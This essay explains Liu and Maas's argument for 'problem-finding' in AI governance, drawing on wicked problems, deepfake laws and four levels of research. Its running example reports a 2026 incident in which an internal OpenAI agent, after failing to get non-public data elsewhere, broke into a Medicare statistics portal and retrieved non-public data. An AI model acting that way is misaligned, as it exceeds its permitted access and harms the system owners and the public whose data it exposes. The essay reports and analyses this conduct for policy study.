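# "Solving for X?": Liu and Maas on finding the AI governance problems nobody has yet identified

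## The paper and the ideas it builds on

*Solving for X?*, by Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs M. Maas, is an article about how researchers and policymakers choose which problems to work on in governing artificial intelligence (AI). It was published in volume 126 of *Futures* in February 2021. Liu and Maas argue that AI governance strategies have mostly addressed separate problems that were already clearly defined. They call this problem-solving and propose adding problem-finding, which means looking for problems nobody has yet recognised or asking whether recognised problems are framed well. This account is based on the article's published abstract and related writings.

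Liu and Maas argue that AI governance researchers should look for new problems as well as work on known ones. They write in the abstract that problem-solving approaches "may be necessary, but are also insufficient" for many of the problems AI creates or drives, and they offer problem-finding as a "complementary framework". They give five reasons why problem-solving falls short on its own, and they sort governance research into four levels, two for each orientation. On this view, an agency that writes crash-test rules for self-driving cars does useful work, but it would be a problem if everyone in the field did that kind of work and no one had the job of asking what the rules leave out.

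AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, and the term also refers to the study of them. It includes statutes, technical standards, agreements between states, and a company's own conditions for releasing a model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a proposal for overseeing the most advanced systems, aims for "a modicum of order" and rejects the hope of absolute control. The proposal is also a good example of problem-solving, because it takes one task, keeping advanced AI systems safe, secure and reliable, and sets aside self-driving cars, robots and drones. It justifies this narrow scope by arguing that AI has so many uses, and its capabilities spread so quickly to small developers, that a single regime for everything is probably out of reach for now. That is a good argument for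 working on one defined problem at a time, and it is compatible with the position in Liu and Maas's abstract.

### Wicked problems

Liu and Maas link the shortfall of problem-solving to the "wicked problems" that AI creates or drives. The term comes from planning. Ruhl and Salzman (2020), in their *Introduction* to a law-review symposium on wicked problems, trace it to a seminar in the late 1960s. Horst Rittel, of the architecture department at the University of California, Berkeley, described there a class of social problems with confusing information, many decision-makers and conflicting values. Rittel and his colleague Melvin Webber gave the full account in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973). They were addressing planners and other professionals who had succeeded with what the paper called tame problems and expected the same methods to work on the rest.

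A tame problem has an agreed statement, and a competent person can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Supplying a town with clean water, which Rittel and Webber credited to the professions as an achievement, is a tame problem because engineers agree on what counts as clean, know the methods, and can check the result in a laboratory. Poverty is a wicked problem. An official who traces it to low wages will turn to wage laws, while a colleague who traces it to bad schools will spend on teachers, and no laboratory test can settle which of them has stated the problem correctly.

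Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. These matter most for an argument about finding problems:

- There is no definitive formulation. People can explain the trouble in several ways, and the explanation they choose determines what kind of answer they look for.
- There is no stopping rule, so planners have no clear point at which they can call the work finished.
- There is no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution. Any measure has a long train of consequences, and some of these can outweigh the benefit that the planners intended.
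- Every attempt counts, because planners cannot undo it and start again.
- Each wicked problem can be a symptom of another one.

*Position* (2026), a paper urging AI researchers to centre their work on the planet as well as on people, argues that people learn what a wicked problem is by acting on it, so they define the problem and design the solution at the same time. If so, adopting a strategy that starts from pre-defined problems means treating much of the work as already done.

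Wickedness is a good reason to question how people have framed a problem they already know, but a weaker reason to go looking for problems nobody has noticed. Everybody knows about poverty, for example, but planners lack a settled way to state it. The reason to look for unnoticed problems comes from Rittel and Webber's picture of society as a network of connected systems, in which, as Ruhl and Salzman report, action at one point can cause worse problems at another. A government that accepts this picture has grounds to look for the new problems early, though that doesn't establish how well anyone can find them.

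By 2019 nearly 3,000 publications had cited the 1973 article. Ruhl and Salzman complain that legal scholars typically call their problem wicked, cite Rittel and Webber, and never return to the idea. The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos object to the concept itself. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, they argue that the ten properties are so vague that on a broad reading every societal problem is wicked and on a narrow reading almost none is. They also think that Rittel and Webber compared social problems with a caricature of science, in which every problem is well defined. Climate modellers who estimate how far the planet will warm are doing technical work, yet their disagreements have political consequences and share some features of wicked problems. Social scientists have also become better at testing policies. Arrhenius and Roussos point to Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who ran field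 experiments on ways of reducing poverty. Poverty is the stock example of a wicked problem, yet researchers can find out whether a particular measure helps poor people even while they disagree about what causes poverty.

Some writers have tried to repair the concept. John Alford and Brian Head, whose work Ruhl and Salzman summarise, replaced the division between tame and wicked problems with degrees of wickedness, which depend on how complex a problem is and how hard it is to get the people involved to cooperate. Andersson and Törnberg distinguished complex systems from complicated ones in *Wickedness and the anatomy of complexity*, which *Futures* published three years before Liu and Maas's article. A shoal of fish is complex because it has many similar members, no central control, and patterns that are hard to foresee. A computer is complicated because it has many specialised parts designed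 to fit together. They argue that wicked problems arise in systems that combine the two, such as societies.

Marchant (2020), in *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem*, defends the concept by using it to argue that there is no single best way to govern emerging technologies, only a collection of second-best strategies that overlap and partly compete. This will not satisfy people who expect an optimum, but those who regard the problem as wicked can stop waiting for one, combine the imperfect tools and try to compensate for the flaws of each. The advice is sensible, but it depends little on the list of ten. Complexity, diversity and uncertainty, which Marchant treats as the defining features, would justify it without the word "wicked".

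Marchant's lesson also differs in that policymakers know roughly what the problem is and settle for an acceptable answer, whereas Liu and Maas want them to doubt whether they have identified the right problems. Liu and Maas's argument can survive the critics if "wicked" means only that people don't agree on how to state some of the problems AI raises, and that the statement they choose will shape policy. It would be harder to defend if it needed all ten properties of wicked problems to hold.

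In *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Doker (2025) applies Rittel and Webber's ten properties to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many domains. To show that AGI lacks a definitive formulation, Doker observes that people who see it as an engineering issue will look to advances in computing, while people who see it as an ethical issue will try to align the system's behaviour with human values. Doker recommends rules that regulators keep revising and a continuous "seeking" that goes beyond searches based on existing knowledge. This seeking comes close to problem-finding.

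However, the article is open to the objection about vagueness. Doker relies partly on experts' disagreement over what "general intelligence" means, which is not the same as a social problem that nobody can formulate. Doker also writes that nobody in the existing literature had yet applied the theory of wicked problems to AGI, though Liu and Maas had by then connected wicked problems with AI in general.

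### Where problem-finding comes from

Problem-finding has a separate history in the psychology of creativity. Liu and Maas name no source for the term in their abstract, so they may have got the idea elsewhere.

The idea of problem-finding is older than the term. Kovar's doctoral dissertation, *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success* (1983), quotes Immanuel Kant on the insight it takes to know which questions to ask. It also cites Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who held in 1938 that finding an answer is often a matter of mere technique. Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* dates the first description of problem-finding to *The Creative Vision*, a 1976 book by the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. But a version of the phrase was in print by February 1966, when *American Psychologist*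 published Sprecher's *On Mackworth's "Problem Finder"*, a one-page response to Mackworth's *Originality*, which had appeared in the journal in January 1965.

Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi distinguished presented problems from discovered ones. Some presented problems only require recalling a formula, as when a pupil is asked for the area of a square with a side of 4. Others require reasoning, as when the pupil is asked to explain how to find the area, though other people already know the answer. In a discovered problem, nobody has posed the question yet, so the person has to come up with it.

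To study problem-finding, the psychologists Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi brought 31 art students one by one into a studio in 1964. They offered each student 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. The student had an hour to choose some, arrange them and draw the result. About half the students settled quickly on an arrangement and spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others picked things up, turned them over, changed the arrangement, erased and began again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi measured problem-finding by how many objects a student handled, how the student explored them and how unusual the choices were.

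They found, with the help of a board of art critics, that the problem-finders had produced more original and more aesthetically compelling work. Five years after graduation, they traced 27 of the students and asked about gallery shows, dealers and sales. The problem-finders had been far more successful. Eight of the 11 students who had shown the least problem-finding had left art altogether.

The results are striking, but they come from a very small group at one institution, the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. The students chose how they worked, so the hour in the studio may only have shown which of them cared more about art and would have stayed in it anyway. Kovar adds that the setting was artificial, and that nobody knows whether the same students would have produced work of very different quality outside it.

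Later research supports a link between problem-finding and creativity, but researchers do not always measure the same thing. Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021), in *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?*, cite a meta-analysis that found a significant positive correlation. They also review individual studies on problem-finding and divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. The results vary, with one study reporting a correlation of 0.75 and another −0.17. In their own study, 90 sixth-graders listed as many problems as they could about school, life and health, a rather different task from arranging objects such as grapes and a gearshift. Abdulla's 2016 dissertation on how problem-finding relates to creativity, *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis*, describes problem-finding as a topic that researchers discuss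 but rarely study.

Problem-finding may not be distinct from problem-solving. *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) includes formulating significant scientific problems among the tasks that appear to use the same general processes as choosing a chess move or solving a laboratory puzzle. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi allowed for some overlap, since in their model people go on redefining a problem while they solve it. If finding and solving problems draw on the same abilities, the case for searching for unrecognised AI problems has to rest on how researchers spend their time. That may be enough for Liu and Maas, because researchers can neglect a task they are able to do.

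The art students are little more than an analogy for policy. Their work shows that people given an open task differ in how long they keep the question open, and that in one field critics preferred the work of those who kept it open longer. It doesn't show that a ministry would govern better by doing the same. Critics reward originality in a drawing, but an original policy can be harmful. And while a student who explored for too long had to rush a sketch, officials who keep reconsidering as a technology spreads leave other people exposed to its risks.

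Research on problem-finding in schools and firms is closer to governance, and Kovar treats it as a separate, practical strand. In a 1976 study, Guthrie found that most teachers could not name the crucial problems affecting them in the classroom, though some could. This is modest evidence that people inside an institution can miss its main problems, but it leaves open whether a deliberate search by someone else would find them.

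## Why working only on known problems may fall short

In the abstract of their 2021 article, Liu and Maas mention five reasons why problem-solving approaches to AI governance "fail or fall short", but they do not list them there. The closest published statement is in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020), where Liu, Maas and colleagues describe a "five-fold" problem with regulating AI one use at a time. The two sets of reasons may overlap, but the abstract doesn't give enough detail to check. Liu, Maas and colleagues used the 2020 points to argue for a general model of how AI disrupts law, while Liu and Maas use the 2021 reasons to argue for problem-finding.

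Liu and colleagues worry that lawmakers and scholars will respond to each AI problem as it appears and never address the cause. Their first example is the debate about autonomous weapons. Lawyers asked who is liable when such a weapon causes harm, how to prevent accidents that set off further accidents, and how to treat a machine that is partly a tool and partly an actor. They considered these questions under the laws of war, but the same questions apply to many other AI systems and soon came up again with self-driving cars.

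### The five-fold problem

The five points, in the order in which Liu and colleagues give them, are:

1. Attention follows publicity. Lawmakers respond to hype, laboratory demonstrations and shocking cases of misuse, which may not be where AI puts the most strain on the law. Developers meanwhile settle how the systems work, and regulators who arrive afterwards have fewer ways to influence them.
2. Regulators treat symptoms. They deal with autonomous weapons under the laws of war and self-driving cars under the highway code, try to restore the previous order in each field, and learn little about what the technologies have in common.
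3. Without a framework, lawyers can see patterns only in retrospect. They struggle to tell a superficial difficulty, which existing law can absorb, from a structural one, which a quick legal fix may entrench.
4. Working sector by sector favours immediate practical questions, such as who pays after an accident. Lawmakers set indirect effects aside as ethical matters, even when those effects could change how regulation works.
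5. A search for a once-and-for-all solution assumes that technology, law and society will stand still. Regulators may think they have solved a problem when they have only dealt with its latest symptom.

These points support problem-finding to different degrees. If publicity and sector boundaries determine what lawmakers look at, some problems probably get no attention, and a deliberate search might help. But the complaints about symptoms and missing frameworks mostly concern problems that lawyers already know and have sorted badly, so organising them better might be enough. Regulators can also guard against the assumption that nothing will change by reviewing their rules regularly, which is already part of good problem-solving.

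### The first deepfake laws

Liu and colleagues use deepfakes to make their argument. These are fake videos, images or recordings made with AI to look or sound genuine. The technique emerged in 2017, and they say public debate and much academic work then concentrated on two dangers: fake pornography that harms the person shown, and fake political footage that harms democracy. They argue that the first laws, which Virginia, California and China adopted in 2019, had the same narrow focus.

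Virginia amended an existing statute on intimate images. The Virginia General Assembly's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2019) makes it a crime to maliciously spread or sell a nude image of another person "created by any means whatsoever" with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. The current section of the same name in the Code of Virginia expressly protects people whose pictures were used to make a fake, if they are recognisable. It does not hold internet providers responsible for what others post.

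California passed AB 602, which deals with pornography (DWT, 2019), and AB 730, which deals with elections. According to the official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730* (2019), the election law prohibits distributing a deceptively manipulated image or recording of a candidate in the 60 days before an election, if done with actual malice and the intent to damage the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. The ban exempts satire and material with a notice that it has been manipulated. It was due to expire in 2023, but the California Legislature's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024) records a later expiry date of January 2027.

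Liu and colleagues describe China's measure as a ban, though it was mainly a labelling rule. According to China Justice Observer's summary, people who use deep learning or virtual reality to make "unreal" audio or video must label it conspicuously and may not use it to spread false news. Xinhua (2019) reported that the regulator was concerned about illegal and malicious information and about violations of people's rights, a broader set of concerns than pornography and elections.

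Liu and colleagues think this way of framing deepfakes missed several things. People can also mislead the public with "cheap fakes" made with simpler editing tools, and propagandists may find fake text more useful than fake video. Technical fixes also don't last long. Early detectors looked for faces that didn't blink or had badly drawn teeth, but new deepfake techniques corrected both flaws within months.

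In their most important objection, Liu and colleagues suggest that a loss of trust in all digital media may be a deeper danger than the one lawmakers worried about, that the public would believe fakes. Without that trust, a politician caught on camera could dismiss the genuine recording as a fake. They borrow the philosopher Regina Rini's idea that recordings act as an "epistemic backstop", because people describe events more reliably when they know a recording might contradict them. That check weakens if nobody trusts recordings.

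The statutes only partly fit this criticism. Virginia's wording does not depend on any particular technology, and the California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting noted that AB 730 covered any intentional manipulation that a reasonable observer would take for authentic. Both laws therefore apply to cheap fakes. Marc Berman, who wrote the California bill, also warned that deepfakes make it easier to dismiss real events as fake, an effect he called by its established name, "the liar's dividend". He knew about this deeper problem but still proposed a rule limited to candidates and election periods.

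Opponents of an earlier version of the bill, including the American Civil Liberties Union of California, had also seen the danger. They argued that voters would trust anything without a warning label, and that people could use the court procedure to make false claims of fakery more convincing. They also said that federal law prevented the rule from applying to social media. Both sides had already identified the problem, so California's difficulty in 2019 was finding a remedy that complied with constitutional and federal limits.

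The law that AB 730 replaced is better evidence for Liu and colleagues' argument. In 1997 a candidate for the Illinois legislature put his own face over someone else's in a campaign brochure, so it looked as if he had attended a bill signing. California responded in 1998 with an act on superimposed photographs in campaign material. Legislators then left it unchanged for more than 20 years, while people found new ways to alter sound and video.

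### What lawmakers did next

The U.S. Congress did not pass a federal law against sexual deepfakes until 2025. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or forged, without their consent, subject to conditions such as harm to the victim. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Online platforms had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal, and they must take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Newsroom America reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this duty, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026.

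The act is useful but narrow. It covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. Platforms need only make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies", so a victim may have to report an altered copy separately. A broader bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a federal right over AI copies of a person's voice and likeness. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) put the maximum liability for platforms at $750,000 per work. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that what appears to be the same bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee after a few senators raised free-speech concerns.

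The European Union has gone further by regulating the systems that produce the fakes. Under its AI Act, duties to label deepfakes took effect on 2 August 2026 for newly launched systems, according to the law firm Cooley. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to meet the related transparency duties, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A ban on "nudifier" apps, which undress people in pictures, took effect the same day, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

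According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, this ban was missing from the Commission's proposal of November 2025, and the Council, which represents the member states, introduced it in March 2026. Between those dates, users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused an outcry by getting it to undress people, including children, in pictures, as Mike Masnick recounts on the blog Techdirt. Liu and colleagues would expect this order of events if attention follows shocking incidents, though it does not prove that the Grok affair led to the ban.

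China widened its rules in stages. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in translation in the legal archive AGORA, took effect in January 2023 and cover text as well as voices, images and virtual scenes. Providers of tools for editing faces or voices must carry out security assessments and prompt users to get consent from the people whose faces or voices they edit. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), also in AGORA, added a requirement for visible labels and hidden metadata. Caixin Global (2025) reported that China began enforcing this requirement in September 2025.

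This history partly supports Liu and colleagues. Lawmakers in Virginia, California, Washington and Brussels have kept returning to sexual images, where the victims are easy to identify and the cases are shocking. They had good reason to, because forged pornography is a serious harm in itself as well as a symptom of a larger problem. But laws on sexual images can't stop a politician from calling a genuine recording fake. Labelling rules come closer to addressing trust in recordings, but people who make fakes can ignore them, so a missing label doesn't prove that a recording is real.

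However, regulators did not treat the problem as solved. China extended its rules to text, which Liu and colleagues had said the debate was neglecting, and the EU moved from labels to a ban on certain systems. Lawmakers made these changes through ordinary revision.

Broader rules can also go wrong. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Masnick thinks people should shun these apps, but he considers the law badly drafted, far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. If a court agrees, the state will have to start again, and a narrower law might have protected people sooner.

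### Whether a deliberate search would do better

Even if narrow rules miss important problems, a deliberate search might miss them too. To justify the effort, researchers would have to find problems that others had overlooked, early enough for someone to act on them, and without raising too many false alarms. The deepfake example does not show that they can, because Liu and colleagues took the worry about public distrust from writers already discussing it, and Berman had heard of it too. The example is some evidence that scholars can recognise a harm in advance, but doing so did not produce a remedy in this case.

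Liu and colleagues also concede that law can be "surprisingly resilient to moderate exogenous shocks" because it adapts gradually. But they argue that lawyers who rely on this resilience overlook the indirect ways a new technology can unsettle existing law, and they call for vigilance about unanticipated effects. However, officials could be vigilant by monitoring what AI does and responding quickly, without a separate search for unknown problems.

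Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, recommend an approach centred on monitoring. They compared three texts about the future of AI: a warning of human extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a manifesto for faster progress by the investor Marc Andreessen, and a statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harm to marginalised communities. They found that all three present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the author's preferred remedy. They argue that such stories leave policymakers with too few options.

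Oldenburg and Papyshev would have policymakers start from what AI systems have already done. Officials would collect and publish cases of harm and benefit, test policies in pilot programmes, and revise them as results came in. They would also give victims better ways to complain and obtain redress, since few AI incidents now lead to compensation. Officials can check whether this approach is working, and because recorded harms are real, they are less likely to spend years guarding against something that never happens.

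Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise the EU's AI Act for sorting systems into risk categories in advance, because a supposedly low-risk system can cause harm when someone misuses it in a particular setting. Like Liu and Maas, they distrust problems that regulators have defined beforehand. Liu and Maas respond by looking for problems that nobody has recognised, and Oldenburg and Papyshev by watching what happens and correcting course.

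The obvious objection is that some harms become visible only when it is too late to correct them. Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss this objection and cite Maas's later work among the writings that raise it. They answer that policymakers can treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test, and give nuclear power as an example. American regulators updated their safety rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and they use models to estimate the probability of accidents that have not yet happened. But Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that people survived those accidents and learned from them, whereas those who fear an AI catastrophe think there may be no second chance. They observe that most AI failures so far have been visible and gradual, and leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds.

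Past failures are weak evidence on this point because they cannot include a catastrophe that allows no second chance. The objection also applies to far less dramatic harms. A register of incidents works well for events a person can report, such as a forged photograph or a car crash, but nobody files a complaint because voters have become slightly less willing to believe recordings. Officials could track that change with repeated surveys, but only if someone suspected that trust might fall and the surveys began before it had fallen very far.

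## The four levels of governance research

A government can monitor only the changes someone has thought to look for, so the questions researchers ask matter a great deal. Liu and Maas propose four levels of governance research. Level 0 ("business-as-usual") and Level 1 ("governance puzzle-solving") are forms of problem-solving, while Level 2 ("governance Disruptor-Finding") and Level 3 ("Charting Macrostrategic Trajectories") are forms of problem-finding.

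Liu and Maas name the four levels in their abstract but don't define them there. The descriptions below of what researchers ask, assume and produce at each level are interpretations based on the names and on Liu and Maas's other work. The running example is an added illustration, a security breach in Australia that happened five years after the article came out.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was using an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare,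 the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

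### Level 0: business as usual

At Level 0, researchers ask how existing rules and institutions apply to a new case. They assume the case is a familiar one in a new form, which is often true, and produce guidance, advice on enforcement and technical fixes. Liu and colleagues borrow an example from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who observed that traffic rules still apply to cars with electric windows, so nobody needs to clarify the law.

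A Level 0 researcher would treat the Medicare breach as a website security problem. According to OpenAI's email, the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. A human intruder could have used the same flaw. Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw and worked on securing the system, and a researcher might add advice on how often an agency should check its inbox for security tips. This work is useful, but it can all be done without asking why an AI agent with a research task was breaking into websites.

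It can be hard to tell whether this level is enough. Liu and colleagues note that lawmakers may leave the law alone because a technology has changed nothing important, but also because of neglect, lobbying or deadlock. If the technology is disruptive, Liu and colleagues expect the strain on the law to grow and cause further trouble later.

### Level 1: governance puzzle-solving

Level 1 research starts when someone has identified a gap in existing rules. Researchers look for a rule, standard or institution to close it. They accept others' description of the gap and usually produce a proposal that a legislature or regulator could adopt.

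Most of the Australian government's response fits this level. In September it ordered a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, officials were to examine when AI companies must report incidents, how agencies share information, and whether current offences and penalties are sufficient.

In November the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes as a response to the breach. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents.

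These plans are not yet law. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations call for officials to consider reporting deadlines but create no new duty and set no start date.

The choice of rule also depends on how people describe the gap. OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the breach, but it may not have known about the breach for as many as 54 of those days. A strict duty to report known incidents would have shortened the wait by about a month, or possibly more, depending on when OpenAI's staff found the record, but it would not have helped them find it sooner. If the gap is slow detection, the government needs a different rule, one that requires companies to monitor what their agents do. Good puzzle-solvers may notice this for themselves, so it is a reason to do Level 1 research carefully and only a weak argument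 for a separate level.

### Level 2: governance disruptor-finding

Level 2 researchers look for changes that disrupt the tools or assumptions of governance. They take less for granted than puzzle-solvers, but still assume they can tell a serious disruption from a passing difficulty. They would produce a diagnosis that explains, for example, which legal assumption no longer holds and what depends on it.

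This reading rests partly on Liu's staff page at the University of Copenhagen, which describes a concept of "legal disruption" developed in two papers, one of them in *Futures*. On this view, AI applications become problematic only if they make the law "run out", expose hidden inconsistencies and unfounded presumptions, or otherwise disrupt how society functions. Liu and colleagues set out the fullest version in their two-stage model of 2020.

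The first stage begins with what psychologists call an affordance, a possibility for action that an object or environment offers someone. Liu and colleagues describe three barriers that can keep people from using one. The technology may not exist yet, people may not have noticed what they could do with it, or they may know but refrain for moral or political reasons. Their example of the third barrier is a proposal to connect AI to the control of American nuclear weapons, which serious objections still hold back.

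A "disruptive moment" comes when people get past one of these barriers and the legal system treats the resulting behaviour as a problem. Sometimes a debate about a plausible future use is enough, because it exposes inconsistencies in the law before anyone has used the technology. One invention can cause several such moments years apart, as people discover new uses or lose their reluctance, so anyone who monitors only new products will miss some of them.

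In the second stage, events can follow three paths:

- **Legal development.** Lawmakers adapt the law from within, by filling gaps, clarifying categories, or replacing rules that no longer work. Some scholars argue, for instance, that a loophole in American company law lets people set up a company under the control of an AI system. Legislators could respond by closing it.
- **Legal displacement.** Governments use the technology to do work that the law used to do. Police might combine speed cameras with facial recognition to find and punish traffic offenders automatically. A government could go further and design an environment in which people cannot commit the offence, so that they no longer face a rule they could choose to break or challenge in court.
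- **Legal destruction.** Attempts to regulate keep failing, and the law loses its force. Liu and colleagues cite cyberweapons, for which a global treaty has proved elusive because states struggle to identify attackers, check compliance and overcome political deadlock. More speculatively, individuals could use technology to evade the law altogether, for example by wearing patterns that fool surveillance cameras.

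The paths can overlap. For example, lawmakers may have to write rules on liability and no-fly zones for drones while the police use drones for surveillance and gangs use them to smuggle drugs.

In the Medicare case, a Level 2 researcher would look for an assumption that the agent's behaviour had undermined, perhaps that every break-in involves a person who decided to commit it. Criminal offences often depend on what the accused intended or knew, and OpenAI's staff had asked only for research on medical spending. Taylor (2026), in *Humans or robots?*, describes growing uncertainty about who should be legally responsible as AI becomes more autonomous. When a reporter asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer, according to Information Age.

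The government's review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a harmful model and do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would be an example of legal development. Prosecutors could ask what precautions the company took, and would have less need to prove intent. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, also wanted the government to use AI to find weaknesses in its systems before others do. If officials came to rely on such defences instead of prosecution, that would be displacement.

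Destruction is also possible. The Australian authorities learned of this breach because OpenAI told them. If many agents broke into systems unnoticed, the offence would remain in law, but prosecutors could rarely use it.

The example gives Level 2 some support, because Liu and colleagues had already raised the question of responsibility in 2020. But Australian officials reached much the same question through an ordinary review, because their instructions included checking whether existing offences were adequate. Levels 1 and 2 may be hard to separate in practice, since working on a defined gap for long enough can reveal a faulty assumption behind it.

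Liu and colleagues admit that the model doesn't show which path events are likely to take, and that they would need more detail to identify a disruptive moment as it happens. Researchers can use the model to organise what they have found, but it gives them limited help with finding problems early.

### Level 3: charting macrostrategic trajectories

At Level 3, researchers ask where society is heading over the long term and which present choices will be hard to reverse. Liu and Maas write of "path-dependent societal trajectories to avert" and of shared visions that could rally global communities. This research would produce scenarios, long-term strategies and warnings about decisions that close off later options. It assumes that people can foresee enough of the future to guide their choices, and that they can agree on which outcomes to pursue, or at least which to avoid.

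The work could be more ordinary than the stories about superintelligent machines that its name may suggest. According to his University of Copenhagen page, Liu is more interested in how civilisation could decline through poor governance than in spectacular hazards that might wipe out humanity. He is concerned that such a decline might depend on regulatory arrangements governments are putting in place now.

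For Australia, a Level 3 researcher might ask how dependent the country will become on a few foreign AI companies. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the breach had intensified scrutiny of data-centre approvals and of technology relations with the United States. If ministries come to rely on AI from the companies they regulate, a future government could find it hard to enforce penalties against them. The researcher might also consider what goals to aim for. PM&C mentions Australia's part in work on common international standards for reporting AI safety incidents, a modest example of a goal that several countries could share.

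A single breach whose direct effects Albanese called minor can't test such forecasts. The incident is a good reason to ask about dependence, but a researcher would need evidence from procurement, energy and trade policy to say what course the country was on.

### The limits Liu and Maas acknowledge

Liu and Maas end their abstract by listing four topics under the "nuances, implications, and shortcomings" of their framework. They don't explain the topics there, so these readings are also tentative.

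"Intra-level failure modes" are probably the ways research can go wrong within a level. Puzzle-solvers might write rules that fit only the latest incident, while people searching for disruptors might raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues mention some legal work that now looks odd, including 1960s scholarship proposing a treaty on the centre of the Earth and 1970s proposals to regulate weather control. They think such preparation could still be prudent if it stays flexible. But a detailed treaty can commit governments to the problems its drafters expected and make it harder to respond to other problems.

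"Between-level complementarities" sound more like an advantage than a limit. Liu and Maas may mean that researchers at one level need results from another. In the Medicare case, Services Australia's technical staff established what the agent had done to the server, and lawyers need those facts to decide which assumption has failed. A diagnosis from Level 2 has little practical use until someone turns it into a rule. But people at different levels may never read each other's work, and the abstract includes no procedure for bringing them together.

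Through "within-level path dependencies", early choices may narrow later research at the same level. Liu and colleagues describe something similar in law, where precedent, familiar metaphors and popular understanding restrict which reforms lawmakers consider. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach as a security vulnerability, and the government then commissioned a review of "an AI-driven cyber incident". That description was reasonable, but it may keep officials asking about cybersecurity. They might have asked different questions if they had first described the event as a failure to control an experiment.

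The "Governance Goldilocks Zone" refers to the conditions under which people can govern an issue at all. Astronomers use "Goldilocks zone" for the region around a star where a planet is neither too hot nor too cold for liquid water. One possible reading is that the governance zone is the period when regulators know enough about a technology to act and still have the power to do so. Liu and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote that people cannot predict a technology's social effects early on, and that once those effects are clear, the technology is extremely difficult to control.

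On another reading, the zone depends on the kind of problem. Some problems, like electric windows, are too minor or familiar to need new governance. For others, there may be no rule that states could agree on and enforce, as has been the case so far with cyberweapons. On either reading, the idea limits what problem-finding can achieve, because researchers could discover a serious problem outside the zone without learning how to govern it.

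### The objection to speculative futures

Some scholars think research on distant AI futures does harm by taking attention from people whom AI is hurting now. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it will destroy humanity or civilisation. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would become unavoidable. Many papers tied the loss of control to states such as consciousness, which nobody can observe from outside. Few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

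Bareis and colleagues argue that this speculation gets in the way of regulating present harms. One of their examples is SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing and liability that the governor vetoed. Its stated concerns included AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Critics said such bills distract policymakers from immediate problems. Sceptics of existential risk usually point to problems such as the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

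This is a serious objection to Level 3, where researchers also make claims that nobody can test for years. The evidence is limited, though, because a review of papers can show that their arguments are weak but not that lawmakers would otherwise have spent the time on present harms. Bareis and colleagues also left out books and blogs, which they acknowledge dominate the debate and which may contain better or worse arguments.

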